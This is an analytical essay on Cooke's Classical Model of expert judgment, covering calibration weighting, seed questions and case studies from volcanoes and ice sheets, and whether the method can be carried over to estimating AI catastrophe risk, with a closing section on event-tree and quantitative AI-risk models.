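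The published version, *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (2020), raised the figures for averaging whole distributions to 46% with equal weights and 65% with performance weights.

The 65% improvement means that the baseline's typical error is 1.65 times as large as performance weighting's, so performance weighting cuts the error by 39%, although the article calls this a 65% reduction. The 46% improvement corresponds to a 32% cut, and the working paper's 43% and 29% correspond to cuts of 30% and 22%. Most of the benefit therefore comes from asking experts for ranges and averaging their distributions, which needs no seed questions. Adding performance weights reduces the remaining error by about 12%.

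One question from a panel of 48 experts shows why the baseline does badly. US inspectors tested 11,277 samples of ground beef for salmonella in 2016, and the experts estimated how many were positive. The true number was 200. The experts' 50% points averaged 533 because a few guesses were very high, while the medians of both combined distributions were close to 200. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, finds that experts' single-number forecasts include many extreme errors. His simulations show that when errors follow this pattern, the average may not stabilize, however many forecasts it includes.

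### Luck, unstable weights and cost

If the differences between experts were only luck, such as a good day or a convenient set of seeds, weighting by them would add only noise. Cooke and colleagues tested this idea, which they call the random expert hypothesis, by scrambling the panels. For a panel of 15, a computer creates an imaginary expert by drawing one of the 15 real answers at random for each seed, then creates another from the remaining answers, and so on until it has 15. If one panel member is much better than the others, scrambling spreads that person's good answers across the panel. The panel's average score then drops, because the accuracy score falls steeply with each extra miss. If the original differences were luck, scrambling has no systematic effect on the average.

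The computer scrambled each panel 1,000 times. Under the luck hypothesis, the real panel's average accuracy would be expected to exceed that of 95% of its scrambled versions in two or three of the 49 studies. It did so in 20. Cooke and colleagues overwhelmingly reject the hypothesis for the studies as a group, but they estimate that rejecting it for every panel individually would be a mistake in about 11 cases.

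This result doesn't rule out equal weighting, though they argue that it does because they think equal weighting makes sense only if experts don't differ. Experts can differ in skill while 10 or 15 seed questions are too few to measure the differences, and equal weights may then do better than badly estimated ones. Scrambling also uses only the seed questions, so it can't show that someone who is good at them is equally good at the target questions.

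The weights are sensitive to the choice of seeds. Colson and Cooke report that removing one seed can change an expert's accuracy score by a factor of three or more. In a Delft thesis, *Cooke's Classical Model*, de Nooy (2025) removed one expert or one seed at a time from 49 studies and recalculated each combination's accuracy score. With performance weights that included an optimised cutoff, the scores were mostly steadier than with equal weights. They hardly changed in panels of 21 or more experts, although few panels were that large. This answers only part of the criticism, because a combination can keep a similar score while most of the weight shifts from one expert to another, which can change the answer to the target question.

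In *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015), Bolger and Rowe argue that reliable measures of expertise are too hard to construct for unequal weights to bring much benefit. Cooke and colleagues reply that analysts spend most of their time writing clear target questions, which they should do anyway and which makes good seed questions easier to find. They consider the shortage of people qualified to run a study a bigger obstacle.

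The scrambling test and the cross-validation results are good evidence that seeds measure something real. But the gain over equally weighted distributions is moderate, and performance weighting did worse in seven of the 49 studies. Much of the favourable evidence also comes from the method's inventor and his collaborators, such as Mazzuchi, who worked on Eggstaff's study as well as on the papers with Cooke. Colson and Cooke sensibly suggest running the cross-validation for each new study and considering equal weights if performance weights do better only on the seeds used to set them.

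### Forecasting a volcano on Montserrat

Volcanologists took up the method after a public failure. In 1976, the authorities on the Caribbean island of Guadeloupe evacuated a large population for several months because of volcanic unrest, but the expected eruption never came. The scientists had quarrelled in front of journalists and politicians, and their field lost credibility. *Structured Elicitation of Expert Judgment for Probabilistic Hazard and Risk Assessment* (Aspinall, 2006) describes how Aspinall and a colleague responded by proposing the Classical Model for future crises. They had a chance to use it in July 1995, when the Soufrière Hills volcano on Montserrat became active after 400 years. The volcano occupies a third of the small island, and its pyroclastic flows, fast avalanches of hot gas and ash, kill almost everyone in their path.

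In the first weeks, the team hurriedly wrote a small set of seed questions. One was what share of volcano deaths worldwide had come from pyroclastic flows, and another was the cost of a well-known evacuation. Over the next decade, more than 70 scientists and technical staff worked on the monitoring, and nearly all answered the seed questions. The team then regularly asked them how likely different events were, such as a collapse of the growing lava dome or flows in a particular direction. Analysts used the combined answers to estimate how likely the volcano was to kill a given number of people within six months. By September 2001, they could show officials how much moving the exclusion zone boundary would reduce that risk, and how the risk compared with that from hurricanes and earthquakes.

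Scores on the seed questions gave the top expert 48,000 times the weight of the bottom one. Aspinall explains that people who commission studies often find such ratios hard to accept. Analysts can shrink them by calculating the accuracy scores as if there had been fewer seed questions, which makes it harder to tell experts apart. Assuming half as many reduced the ratio to 174 to 1, and assuming a third as many reduced it to 27 to 1. The combined ranges became wider because experts with outlying views gained influence. Aspinall sees this as a cautious way to represent the group's uncertainty. The adjustment also moves the method towards equal weighting, by an amount that depends on the analyst's judgment rather than the experts' performance.

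Aspinall lists practical benefits. People answered semi-confidentially, so they could be frank about life-and-death questions. Local technicians had a say, though a traditional hierarchy would probably have ignored them. The team also kept a record that others could audit. But he concedes that seed questions are harder to justify in volcanology than in a more precisely defined field such as weather forecasting.

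He doesn't compare the weighted forecasts with equal-weight ones, so the Montserrat case doesn't show whether the weights improved the advice. Colson and Cooke left the island's data out of their 33 studies because the same experts took part repeatedly, and their analysis treats panels as independent. The case is stronger evidence that scientists will accept scoring, even in an emergency, when they consider the resulting procedure fair.

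### Two panels on melting ice sheets

The ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica could raise sea level a great deal this century, but models of how they break up give different results. Jonathan Bamber and Aspinall published a Classical Model study of the ice sheets in 2013, with ten experts and 11 seed questions. When each expert had a single weight for all questions, one expert received all the weight. That expert's distributions were three times as informative as the equal-weight combination and slightly less accurate (0.40 against 0.49). The combined score was 2.5 times as high as with equal weights on the seed questions, but 12% lower in cross-validation, which suggests that relying on the expert who did best on the 11 questions was slightly worse than using all ten.

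Bamber, Aspinall, Cooke and others published a larger study in 2019. For 5°C of warming, its median estimate was that the ice sheets would add 51 centimetres to sea level by 2100, and it gave a 5% chance of more than 178 centimetres. The validation data for this panel cover 20 experts and 16 seeds. Cooke and colleagues say that agreeing on the best seeds took longer than writing them.

They also used the panel to show the limits of cross-validation. The code calculated weights from each of the 560 possible sets of 13 seeds out of 16. Twelve of the 20 experts never received any weight. Of the other eight, seven had a weight that ranged from zero to 100%, depending on which three seeds the code left out. With a different choice of seeds, the whole estimate could therefore have rested on a different scientist's answers. Cooke and colleagues accept that cross-validation supports the method in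 general, but not any particular set of weights. That is a serious limitation for a figure such as 178 centimetres, which coastal planners may use for decades. An analyst could reduce this problem by lowering the cutoff to keep more experts, and by publishing the equal-weight result next to the weighted one.

### What the fields have in common

Fields that use the Classical Model mostly share three features. Their experts get feedback, so they have had a chance to learn when their ranges are too narrow. Scientists on Montserrat gave probabilities for the next six months and then saw what the volcano did, and glaciologists regularly get new measurements of ice loss. The target questions also concern quantities that somebody could in principle measure, such as centimetres of sea level or the number of contaminated samples. Finally, analysts can find seed questions similar to the target questions,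 as when the Great Lakes panel estimated fish catches for 2006 and 2025.

These features make the method possible, but they don't guarantee that performance weights will outperform equal weights. Six of the 33 studies in Colson and Cooke's analysis concerned volcanoes, earthquakes and related ground movements, or ice sheets. Performance weights did better in only three of those six, compared with 23 of the other 27. With only six studies, the difference may be due to chance. Colson and Cooke found that the numbers of experts and seeds had almost no bearing on the size of the gain. The gain depended most on whether the panel included at least one very accurate expert. In the 49 studies, performance weights typically doubled the combined score when the best expert's accuracy was above 0.5, and raised it by only a fifth when that accuracy was lower.

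Accurate experts may be harder to find where outcomes depend on human decisions. When Cooke and colleagues ranked the panels by the accuracy of their best expert, the panel on political violence came second from last and one on geopolitics was in the lower half. Three of the top five panels were on volcanoes, but other volcano panels ranked much lower, so a panel's subject is only a rough guide to how accurate its best expert will be.

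The time between the seed questions and the target is another problem. The seed questions could test how well the ice-sheet experts judged known quantities, but the target was the state of the ice in 2100. Nobody can yet check whether the experts who did well on the seed questions also judged the target well, and the same doubt applies to any seed questions for AI catastrophe.

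## Whether calibration weighting can be carried over to AI catastrophe

No known published study applies the Classical Model to AI catastrophe, though an obscure one may exist. Neither ESPAI nor XPT gave participants extra weight for better forecasting records. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 specialists, lists structured expert judgment among the possible inputs to a model of AI risk, but treats how to select and combine such inputs as an unsolved problem.

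The argument for using the method has four premises:

1. Experts on AI differ in how accurately they forecast, and analysts can measure the difference.
2. Good seed questions about AI exist.
3. Experts who are more accurate on the seeds are also more accurate about catastrophe.
4. The panel contains the views that matter.

If all four are true, a weighted estimate would be easier to defend than XPT's medians for extinction by AI, 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. The formula will produce an equally precise-looking figure even if one of them is false.

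### How accurate the forecasters have been

AI experts and superforecasters both have a record of underestimating AI progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes an experiment by computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, who tracked forecasts of scores on AI benchmarks (standard tests for comparing AI systems) from 2021 to 2023. On MATH, a set of difficult mathematics problems, the actual scores were at the far upper end of what either group had considered possible.

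XPT's participants made the same mistake. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that now have known answers. The table gives the probability each group assigned to results that AI systems later achieved.

| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
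|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | |

Both groups thought these results unlikely, but the experts gave each one a higher probability. If the four outcomes were independent, multiplying the ratios of the two groups' probabilities would show that the evidence favours the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four depended on how fast large language models improved, so anyone who misjudged that speed was bound to be wrong four times. If the results count as a single surprise, the evidence favours the experts by only about 3 to 1.

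The experts' forecasts on climate technology were less accurate than the superforecasters'. Making a kilogram of hydrogen with renewable electricity cost $7.50 in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

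Over all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put them at about the 3rd percentile. Seed questions could therefore easily distinguish XPT's participants from the public, but would hardly distinguish one group of participants from another.

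The Classical Model weights individuals, who may differ in skill even when their groups do not. In geopolitics, superforecasters have outperformed other forecasters for several years, so lasting skill is possible. Researchers could look for it among AI experts by running Cooke's scrambling test on the XPT's answers. However, participants answered different random selections of the shorter-term questions, so there may be few AI questions that a whole panel answered.

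Performance weights would also have to beat the median of all participants' forecasts, which was more accurate than a typical individual by about one standard deviation and requires no scoring. When nearly everyone errs in the same direction, as XPT's participants did on AI, weights can only favour whoever was least wrong. ESPAI's organisers, quoted by Shendruk, see signs that their respondents are "not accurate forecasters across the range of questions we ask". Cooke's panels gained most from weighting when they included at least one very accurate expert, and it is unclear whether a panel on AI would include one.

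### What ESPAI's milestones can and can't test

ESPAI's 39 milestones can be used as seed questions to find errors in the researchers' combined forecast, but not to rank the researchers. Half the respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of each milestone they were given, which is almost exactly the form of answer the Classical Model uses. But each respondent was asked about only four milestones, and the recommended minimum is 15 seed questions per expert.

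The definition of success is another obstacle. Grace and colleagues call a milestone feasible when one of the best-resourced labs could reach it in less than a year if it chose to. A demonstration proves that a milestone is feasible, but the lack of one proves little because the labs may not have tried. The organisers also kept every task from the 2016 survey, whether or not they thought AI had already done it, so respondents could disagree with them about which milestones still lay ahead.

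Scoring the milestones too early would favour people who expect fast progress. Suppose a perfectly calibrated expert names 2026 as the 10% date for ten milestones. About one of the ten should be feasible by the end of 2026. An analyst who scores only the milestones that have already happened will find one true date at the bottom of the expert's range, and may conclude that the expert's forecasts are too slow. A fair test also counts the other nine, but the analyst knows only that their dates are later than the 10% date, so full scores will have to wait for decades.

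### Three forecasts about the same kind of proof

Mathematics has provided the most dramatic test so far. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of seven unsolved problems, the Millennium Prize Problems, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved only one. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*, on 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to another, the Navier–Stokes problem, produced by a group of its AI agents.

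The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, followed on 20 November. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic found the proof by working with the company's AI model, Claude. Alpöge released 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of an argument, and the next day independent mathematicians confirmed that every step was valid. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarises Alpöge's account, in which he describes guiding the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

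Three projects had collected forecasts of such an event. ESPAI did so in 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports answers from 277 members of its expert panel, and Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) is an open question on a forecasting website. What the two proofs mean for each forecast depends on how its question was worded.

| Who forecast | What has to happen | Forecast | Position after the proofs |
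|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | A leading lab could do it within a year | 50% chance no earlier than the mid-2040s | Apparently met about 20 years early |
| Expert panel, 2025 | AI solves a problem or substantially helps, and the Clay Institute credibly reports a solution | Median 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 | Depends on the Clay Institute's report |
| 17 website users | An AI system "operating independently" solves a problem, and a peer-reviewed journal publishes the proof | Median December 2035 | The Riemann proof doesn't count, because Alpöge guided the work |

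Even the ESPAI result needs care, because the paper's chart shortens each milestone to a label such as "Millennium Prize". An analyst would have to check the full description, especially whether it allows help from mathematicians. The Navier–Stokes solution is the safer example because AI agents produced it.

The panel's rule is stricter than its headline. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) requires credible reports from the Clay Institute that AI found a solution, or that the people who found it testify to substantial help from AI. Help counts as substantial only if at least three of five specialist mathematicians agree that the AI-assisted part is original, important and probably impossible without AI. If there are no credible reports by the deadline, the answer is "No". A computer's approval of the Riemann proof therefore doesn't settle the question,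 because the mathematicians would also have to judge what Alpöge could have done without AI, which is a matter of opinion.

Some panellists seem to have answered a different question. Many of those who gave low probabilities pointed out that the Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before it awards a prize. They thought this made success by 2027 or 2030 almost impossible, whatever AI could do. But the panel's rule requires only a report that someone has found a solution. A panellist who correctly expected AI to solve a problem in 2026 but misread the rule would get a poor score.

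If the answer is "Yes", the question will sharply separate individuals but not professions, because computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers gave similar forecasts. A quarter of the experts gave at least a 50% chance by 2030 and another quarter gave 10% or less, so a "Yes" would favour the optimists by at least five to one. Many of the optimists relied on a January 2025 statement by Google DeepMind's chief executive that the company was within "a year or year and a half" of solving a Millennium problem, but it was a rival company that published a solution, 20 months later. The optimists would therefore earn high weights for a correct forecast even though part of their reasoning was wrong.

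### Seeds from benchmarks and the panel

Some of the panel's other forecasts would suit the Classical Model better. For quantities such as AI's share of electricity use, panellists gave a 25%, 50% and 75% point, so a well-calibrated expert should find a quarter of the true values in each of the four intervals. But an analyst also needs true values, and several are missing:

- Panellists estimated how large AI's effect on society will be by 2040, on a scale from "technology of the month" to an event that changes the fate of the planet. The institute considers the question too subjective ever to settle.
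- No official body reports how much US electricity AI uses. If no credible report appears, the institute will consult at least three experts, whose estimate would then be the "true" answer.
- Panellists saw a figure of 2% for the share of US work hours in which people already used generative AI. A later version of the same study gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%.

The panel also forecast AI's scores on FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics problems. The median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030, and only 23% of experts expected at least 90%, which Murphy and colleagues call saturation. An analyst scoring these forecasts would have to exclude results on Tier 4, a much harder group of problems, because saturation refers only to Tiers 1–3. Some panellists did cite AI's scores of under 10% on Tier 4 when they answered the Millennium question.

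Benchmark forecasts with a one-year deadline are the most promising seeds, because an analyst can score them soon after the panel meets. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people and checked progress in May of that year. They had also asked respondents about risk, so researchers could test whether the accurate forecasters were more or less worried than the others. The interim check shows how much depends on small print:

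- **Software engineering.** OpenAI reported 71.7% for its o3 model on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems. Binksmith and colleagues rejected this figure because it counted the best of five attempts, and kept a record of 70% from single attempts.
- **AI research.** The model o4-mini beat the median human expert across five tasks from a benchmark called RE-Bench, but the forecast covered seven.
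- **Hacking.** The survey gave respondents 35% as the record on a benchmark called Cybench, although a US government institute had already measured 45%.
- **Danger levels.** Respondents forecast how OpenAI would rate its own models in four categories of risk. OpenAI then changed its rating system, which made two of the four forecasts impossible to settle.

OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, with a score of about 24% on FrontierMath, up from a previous best of 2%. That score already exceeded the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before the announcement. Later respondents generally gave higher forecasts. Scoring the two groups together would therefore give some people higher scores for answering a few weeks later.

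Employees of AI companies have a similar advantage. A seed question works only if nobody on the panel knows the answer, but they may have seen the results of unreleased models. OpenAI commissioned the FrontierMath benchmark and has access to most of its problems and solutions, so a high score for an OpenAI employee could reflect access to information more than good judgment. This advantage is hard to remove without excluding the people who know the technology best.

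Benchmark seeds are also correlated, because twenty forecasts for the same December all depend on how good that year's best models turn out to be. Calleo's ceiling of about 15 independent seeds therefore probably applies to them, however many the analyst adds.

There are therefore plenty of possible seed questions about AI capabilities, provided the analyst fixes the wording in advance and asks everyone on the same day. Seed questions about harm are much scarcer. According to Jackson and colleagues, benchmarks are most useful for showing whether a capability exists, and provide little information about how likely people are to use it or how much damage would follow.

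### From seed questions to catastrophe

Benchmark seeds test a person's view of how powerful AI will become, but not of how likely powerful AI is to lead to disaster. In the institute's follow-up to XPT, the sceptics and the concerned participants largely agreed about AI's future power, yet their median estimates for catastrophe differed more than 160-fold. Seeds about what AI can do might have given the two groups similar weights, which would have left that disagreement unchanged.

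Seed questions about loss of control would be more relevant, but Jackson and colleagues point out that such scenarios have no historical analogues and that experts struggle to give informed judgments without earlier data to calibrate on. Splitting the risk into steps may produce seed questions for some of the steps, but the last one, in which people permanently lose control, will still have none.

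XPT allows a direct check on whether short-range accuracy goes with a particular view of extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared the groups' estimates of risk by 2100. The most accurate participants were not consistently more or less worried than the others. The correlations between accuracy and estimates of the various long-range risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

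This result has several possible explanations. Skill at forecasting the next three years may be unrelated to skill at forecasting the next 80. The 38 questions may also be too few to measure a person's skill, especially since many concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or trends that continued. Most of the questions weren't about AI, so a test with only AI questions could come out differently. The experts did better than the superforecasters on AI progress, and their median for extinction by AI was eight times as high. This might suggest that accuracy on AI goes with higher estimates, but the two groups differ in many other ways.

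The Classical Model's performance weighting often gives nearly all the weight to one or two people. If people's accuracy is unrelated to their estimates of catastrophe, this amounts to picking one or two estimates at random. With estimates as widely spread as those of XPT's AI experts, the weighted figure could then fall almost anywhere from one in a thousand to near certainty. Equal weighting would remove this randomness.

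On the resolved questions, individual forecasters did worse than two simple algorithms, one that always predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. If an analyst added the no-change algorithm to the panel, it could earn a high weight. But it would always put the probability of human extinction by AI at zero, because AI has never made humanity extinct. A forecaster can score well on short-range questions by assuming that nothing unusual will happen, but that assumption doesn't help in judging the probability of an unprecedented event.

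Analysts could correct for this if they had feedback on forecasts of catastrophe, but they get almost none. A century without catastrophe favours an expert who said 1% over one who said 6% by only 0.99/0.94, or about 1.05 to 1. It would take about 58 centuries without catastrophe to reach odds of 20 to 1. By comparison, a single gold medal at the mathematical Olympiad favoured XPT's experts over its superforecasters by 3.7 to 1. Nearly all the evidence about who forecasts well will therefore come from questions about things other than catastrophe.

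### How the choice of seeds can decide the answer

Because there is no feedback on the target question, the analyst's choice of seed questions can determine the result. In an invented example, Expert C puts the probability of AI catastrophe at 10% and Expert D puts it at 0.5%. If one set of seed questions gives C a weight of 0.9 and D a weight of 0.1, the combined estimate is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 0.5% = 9.05%. If another set reverses the weights, the estimate is 1.45%.

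Both sets of weights could come from reasonable seeds. Suppose C has a good sense of how fast AI systems improve but expects them to change the economy sooner than they do, while D judges the economic effects well but misjudges the pace of improvement. The analyst has ten seeds about benchmark scores and ten about AI's effects, such as the number of jobs lost or the cost of accidents. The weights in the table are calculated with the Classical Model's accuracy formula, with no cutoff, on the assumption that C and D are equally informative.

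| Seeds | C's true values in the four intervals | D's true values in the four intervals | C's accuracy | D's accuracy | C's weight | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten on benchmarks | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0, 3, 3, 4 | 0.83 | 0.008 | 99% | 9.9% |
| Ten on effects | 4, 3, 3, 0 | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.008 | 0.83 | 1% | 0.6% |
| All twenty | 5, 7, 7, 1 | 1, 7, 7, 5 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 50% | 5.25% |

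C's and D's own estimates stay the same, but the combined estimate varies by a factor of more than 16 depending on which seeds are used. Using all twenty seeds treats benchmarks and effects as equally important, which no score can establish. With 15 seeds on benchmarks and five on effects, C would again rank ahead of D. The same problem arises in XPT, where experts did better on questions about AI and superforecasters did better on questions about climate technology.

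In the Classical Model's usual fields, the target makes the choice of seed questions clear. Few people would object to testing a panel estimating fish catches in 2025 with questions about fish catches in 2006. But two analysts who disagree about how AI could cause a catastrophe will also disagree about which seed questions resemble it. Someone who fears a sudden leap in capability will choose questions about benchmarks, and someone who expects society to adapt will choose questions about how slowly companies and governments adopt new tools. Each choice tends to give more weight to experts who already share the analyst's view.

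Analysts can reduce this problem by publishing the seed questions before anyone answers them and reporting the combined estimate for each reasonable subset. The choice of seeds matters little if these estimates agree, but if they range from 0.6% to 9.9%, as they do for C and D, analysts should report that range as the result.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, accept that feedback on existential risk is slow and that proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. They suggest supplementing ordinary accuracy scores with reciprocal scoring, which measures how well forecasters predict one another's judgments. XPT used such predictions for its long-range questions. Reciprocal scores are available within weeks, but they reward knowledge of what other people think, so they would not penalize a mistake that forecasters share.

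The next group of XPT questions resolves in 2030 and will test forecasts made eight years ahead. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. If Bostrom does affirm it, the result will favour the experts by nine to one. If not, it will favour the superforecasters by only 0.99/0.91, or about 1.09 to 1. The result could therefore greatly strengthen the case for the experts' view of AI progress but barely weaken it. Neither outcome would test whether advanced AI leads to catastrophe.

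### Who is missing from the panel

Performance weighting does remove one distortion in XPT's pooled figures, the advantage of large groups. Suppose eight members of a panel put the risk at 15% and two put it at 1%. With equal weights, the average is 12.2%. If the eight score below the cutoff on the seed questions and the two score above it, the weighted estimate is 1%, and it would still be 1% if the eight were 80. An organiser couldn't change the result by adding like-minded people who forecast poorly, but could still change it by adding ones who forecast well.

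The method shares the weight only among the people who took part. If the two accurate experts in the example had ignored the invitation, the other eight would have received all of it, and the estimate would have been 15%. The optimised cutoff doesn't prevent this, because it always keeps at least the best-scoring participant, however bad their score. A fixed cutoff such as 0.05 is safer because it could give everyone zero weight, which would show that the panel isn't good enough.

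Weighting also can't include people whom career self-selection kept out of the field, because they aren't on the list of experts. Training them to answer seed questions wouldn't replace years of study, and nobody knows what they would believe after that study.

The method may even make refusals more common. A researcher can finish the ESPAI survey in about 15 minutes, but a Classical Model study with 15 seeds and a workshop takes a day or more. Researchers who find the whole subject speculative, as Tim van Erven came to, have the least reason to spend that time. Jackson and colleagues add that there are already few people with both deep knowledge of a field, such as biological weapons, and a good understanding of AI. Classical Model panels typically have around ten members, so losing two or three people can matter more than it would in a survey of thousands.

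Organisers can also define "the views that matter" too narrowly. Murphy and colleagues chose their 339 experts partly for prominence, seeking the people policymakers would be most likely to consult, such as highly cited scientists, well-known economists and senior staff at AI companies. That makes sense for studying influential opinion but is less suitable for estimating a risk, because someone with an unusual but correct argument may have no reputation yet.

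An analyst can estimate how much the experts who declined to take part might matter. Suppose a panel's weighted estimate is 1%, and a well-known researcher who gives 20% declined. If that researcher would have scored as well as the panel's weighted combination, and so received half the weight, the estimate would have been 10.5%. Publishing both figures would show readers how much the result depends on a single refusal, and would give organisers a reason to try harder to recruit critics of every kind.

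### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that probabilities of extinction by AI are too unreliable to inform policy, whoever gives them. In the passage Shendruk quotes, they write that forecasters of this risk lack "any special knowledge, evidence, or models" that would make their guesses better than anyone else's. Shendruk adds that combining such guesses only turns many baseless numbers into one baseless number. If that is right, Cooke's weights would not improve the combined estimate, because even the best-scoring expert has no better grounds for a guess than the rest.

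Forecasters clearly know something about AI. XPT's participants were far more accurate than the public on short-range questions, and the experts gave AI's actual progress two and a half times the probability that the superforecasters did. But Narayanan and Kapoor's claim concerns extinction, and the lack of correlation between accuracy and estimates of extinction supports it. Skill at forecasting benchmarks would answer their objection only if someone showed that it carries over to forecasting extinction.

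Ezra Karger's defence of forecasting suggests a second reply that policymakers can't avoid probabilities, because any decision about a costly safety rule implies one. This is true, but it doesn't make any particular estimate reliable.

If this objection rules out using a 10% estimate to justify restricting AI development, it also rules out using a 0.1% estimate to justify leaving it alone. Officials who require strong evidence of danger before they restrict a technology will conclude that the estimates give them no reason to act. Those who require strong evidence of safety first, as regulators do for new medicines, will conclude that developers haven't met the standard. The unreliability of the estimates doesn't settle who should bear the burden of proof for AI.

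The estimates may still serve the more modest purpose of ranking interventions. Jackson and colleagues note that two risk models can disagree widely about the expected damage and still rank the same interventions in the same order. Experts who put the risk at 0.5% and 10% might likewise agree that testing models for dangerous abilities reduces it more than labelling AI-generated pictures does. Such rankings don't require knowing the true probability, but they do depend on the experts' understanding of how a catastrophe could happen.

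Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strongest against a single performance-weighted percentage. Most readers can recognize a plain survey median as a summary of opinions, but a figure that comes with accuracy scores, a cutoff and weights to two decimal places looks like a measurement. Officials could easily assume that some experts were given more weight for judging catastrophes well, when they were given it for predicting next year's test scores.

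## Breaking the catastrophe into steps that can be estimated

Weighting experts by their record helps little if none of them has grounds for estimating the whole risk. Nuclear engineers faced a similar problem because severe reactor accidents were too rare for them to estimate the risk from past cases. They broke an accident into steps, estimated the probability of each step and multiplied the results.

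### How nuclear safety did it

An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a reactor losing its outside power supply, and branches wherever a safeguard can work or fail. Suppose, with invented figures, that a plant loses outside power once in 20 years. The backup generators then fail one time in 1,000, and when they do, one time in ten the engineers can't restore power before the core is damaged. The frequency of core damage by this route is 0.05 × 0.001 × 0.1, or five in a million per year. If the building around the reactor then fails to contain the radioactive material one time in ten, a release happens once in two million years. That is too rare to observe directly, but engineers can estimate some of the steps from records of power cuts and generator tests. A fault tree works backward from a failure, such as that of the generators, to the combinations of causes that could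 produce it.

Jackson and colleagues date the first large-scale use of both methods to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in 1975. A review led by the physicist Harold Lewis found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty, and the NRC partly rejected the study's findings in 1979. But the study had also traced most of the risk to seemingly minor events rather than the huge failures regulators worried about. The nonprofit SaferAI points out in *Quantitative AI risk assessment* that the accident at Three Mile Island, also in 1979, unfolded in this way.

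The NRC's next major study, NUREG-1150, covered five US plants and appeared in final form in 1990. Engineers had little data on what happens when a reactor melts down, such as how much pressure builds up and whether the containment building withstands it, so the NRC asked panels of experts for probability distributions. Analysts averaged these with equal weights, then ran the accident model many times with values drawn from the averaged distributions, which produced a range of risks instead of a single figure. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) reports that several hundred experts estimated hundreds of quantities over several years.

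Reviewers of the 1987 draft of NUREG-1150 had criticised its use of expert judgment, so the NRC repeated the elicitation, this time training the experts in probability and having them write down their reasons for each estimate. In the 1990s, joint studies by the NRC and the European Commission added seed questions for several panels, which NUREG-1150 had lacked. A later NRC project, published in 2012, relied more on detailed simulations, in which accidents unfolded more slowly and released less radioactive material than earlier studies had calculated. Because the risk was already divided into parts, researchers could replace a panel's judgment on one part when better evidence arrived, which a single figure for the whole accident would not have allowed.

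### Quantitative models of AI risk

SaferAI adapted this approach to AI in December 2025. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* sets out six steps, which its researchers developed on cyberattacks:

1. Analysts choose scenarios by combining a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack. Their categories allow 560 combinations, so they keep only a few.
2. They split each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes per year, the probability that each stage of an attack succeeds, and the damage if all of them do.
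3. They estimate these quantities for attackers who don't use AI, mostly from past incidents.
4. They pick an indicator of AI capability for each quantity, so far always a benchmark.
5. Experts estimate how each quantity changes as AI gets better at the benchmark. They follow the IDEA protocol, answering alone, discussing, and answering again.
6. A computer draws a value for every quantity from one expert's answers, calculates the annual damage, and repeats this many times with different experts.

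In step 5 an expert might hear that a certain benchmark task is the hardest an AI model can solve, and then estimate how likely a criminal gang with that model is to develop a particular kind of malware. The expert gives a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lies between them.

To test whether a reviewer would notice bad inputs, the researchers also falsified three of 12 baseline probabilities before sending them to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. This is encouraging for cyberattacks, where the expert knows roughly what the figures should be, but the same test would mean little for the probability of something nobody has experienced.

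Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine cyberattack scenarios in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Nine human experts made the estimates for one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small company, and their work took eight weeks and cost $10,000. Language models playing experts made the estimates for the other eight. In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of late 2025 raised the expected damage compared with the same scenario without AI. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

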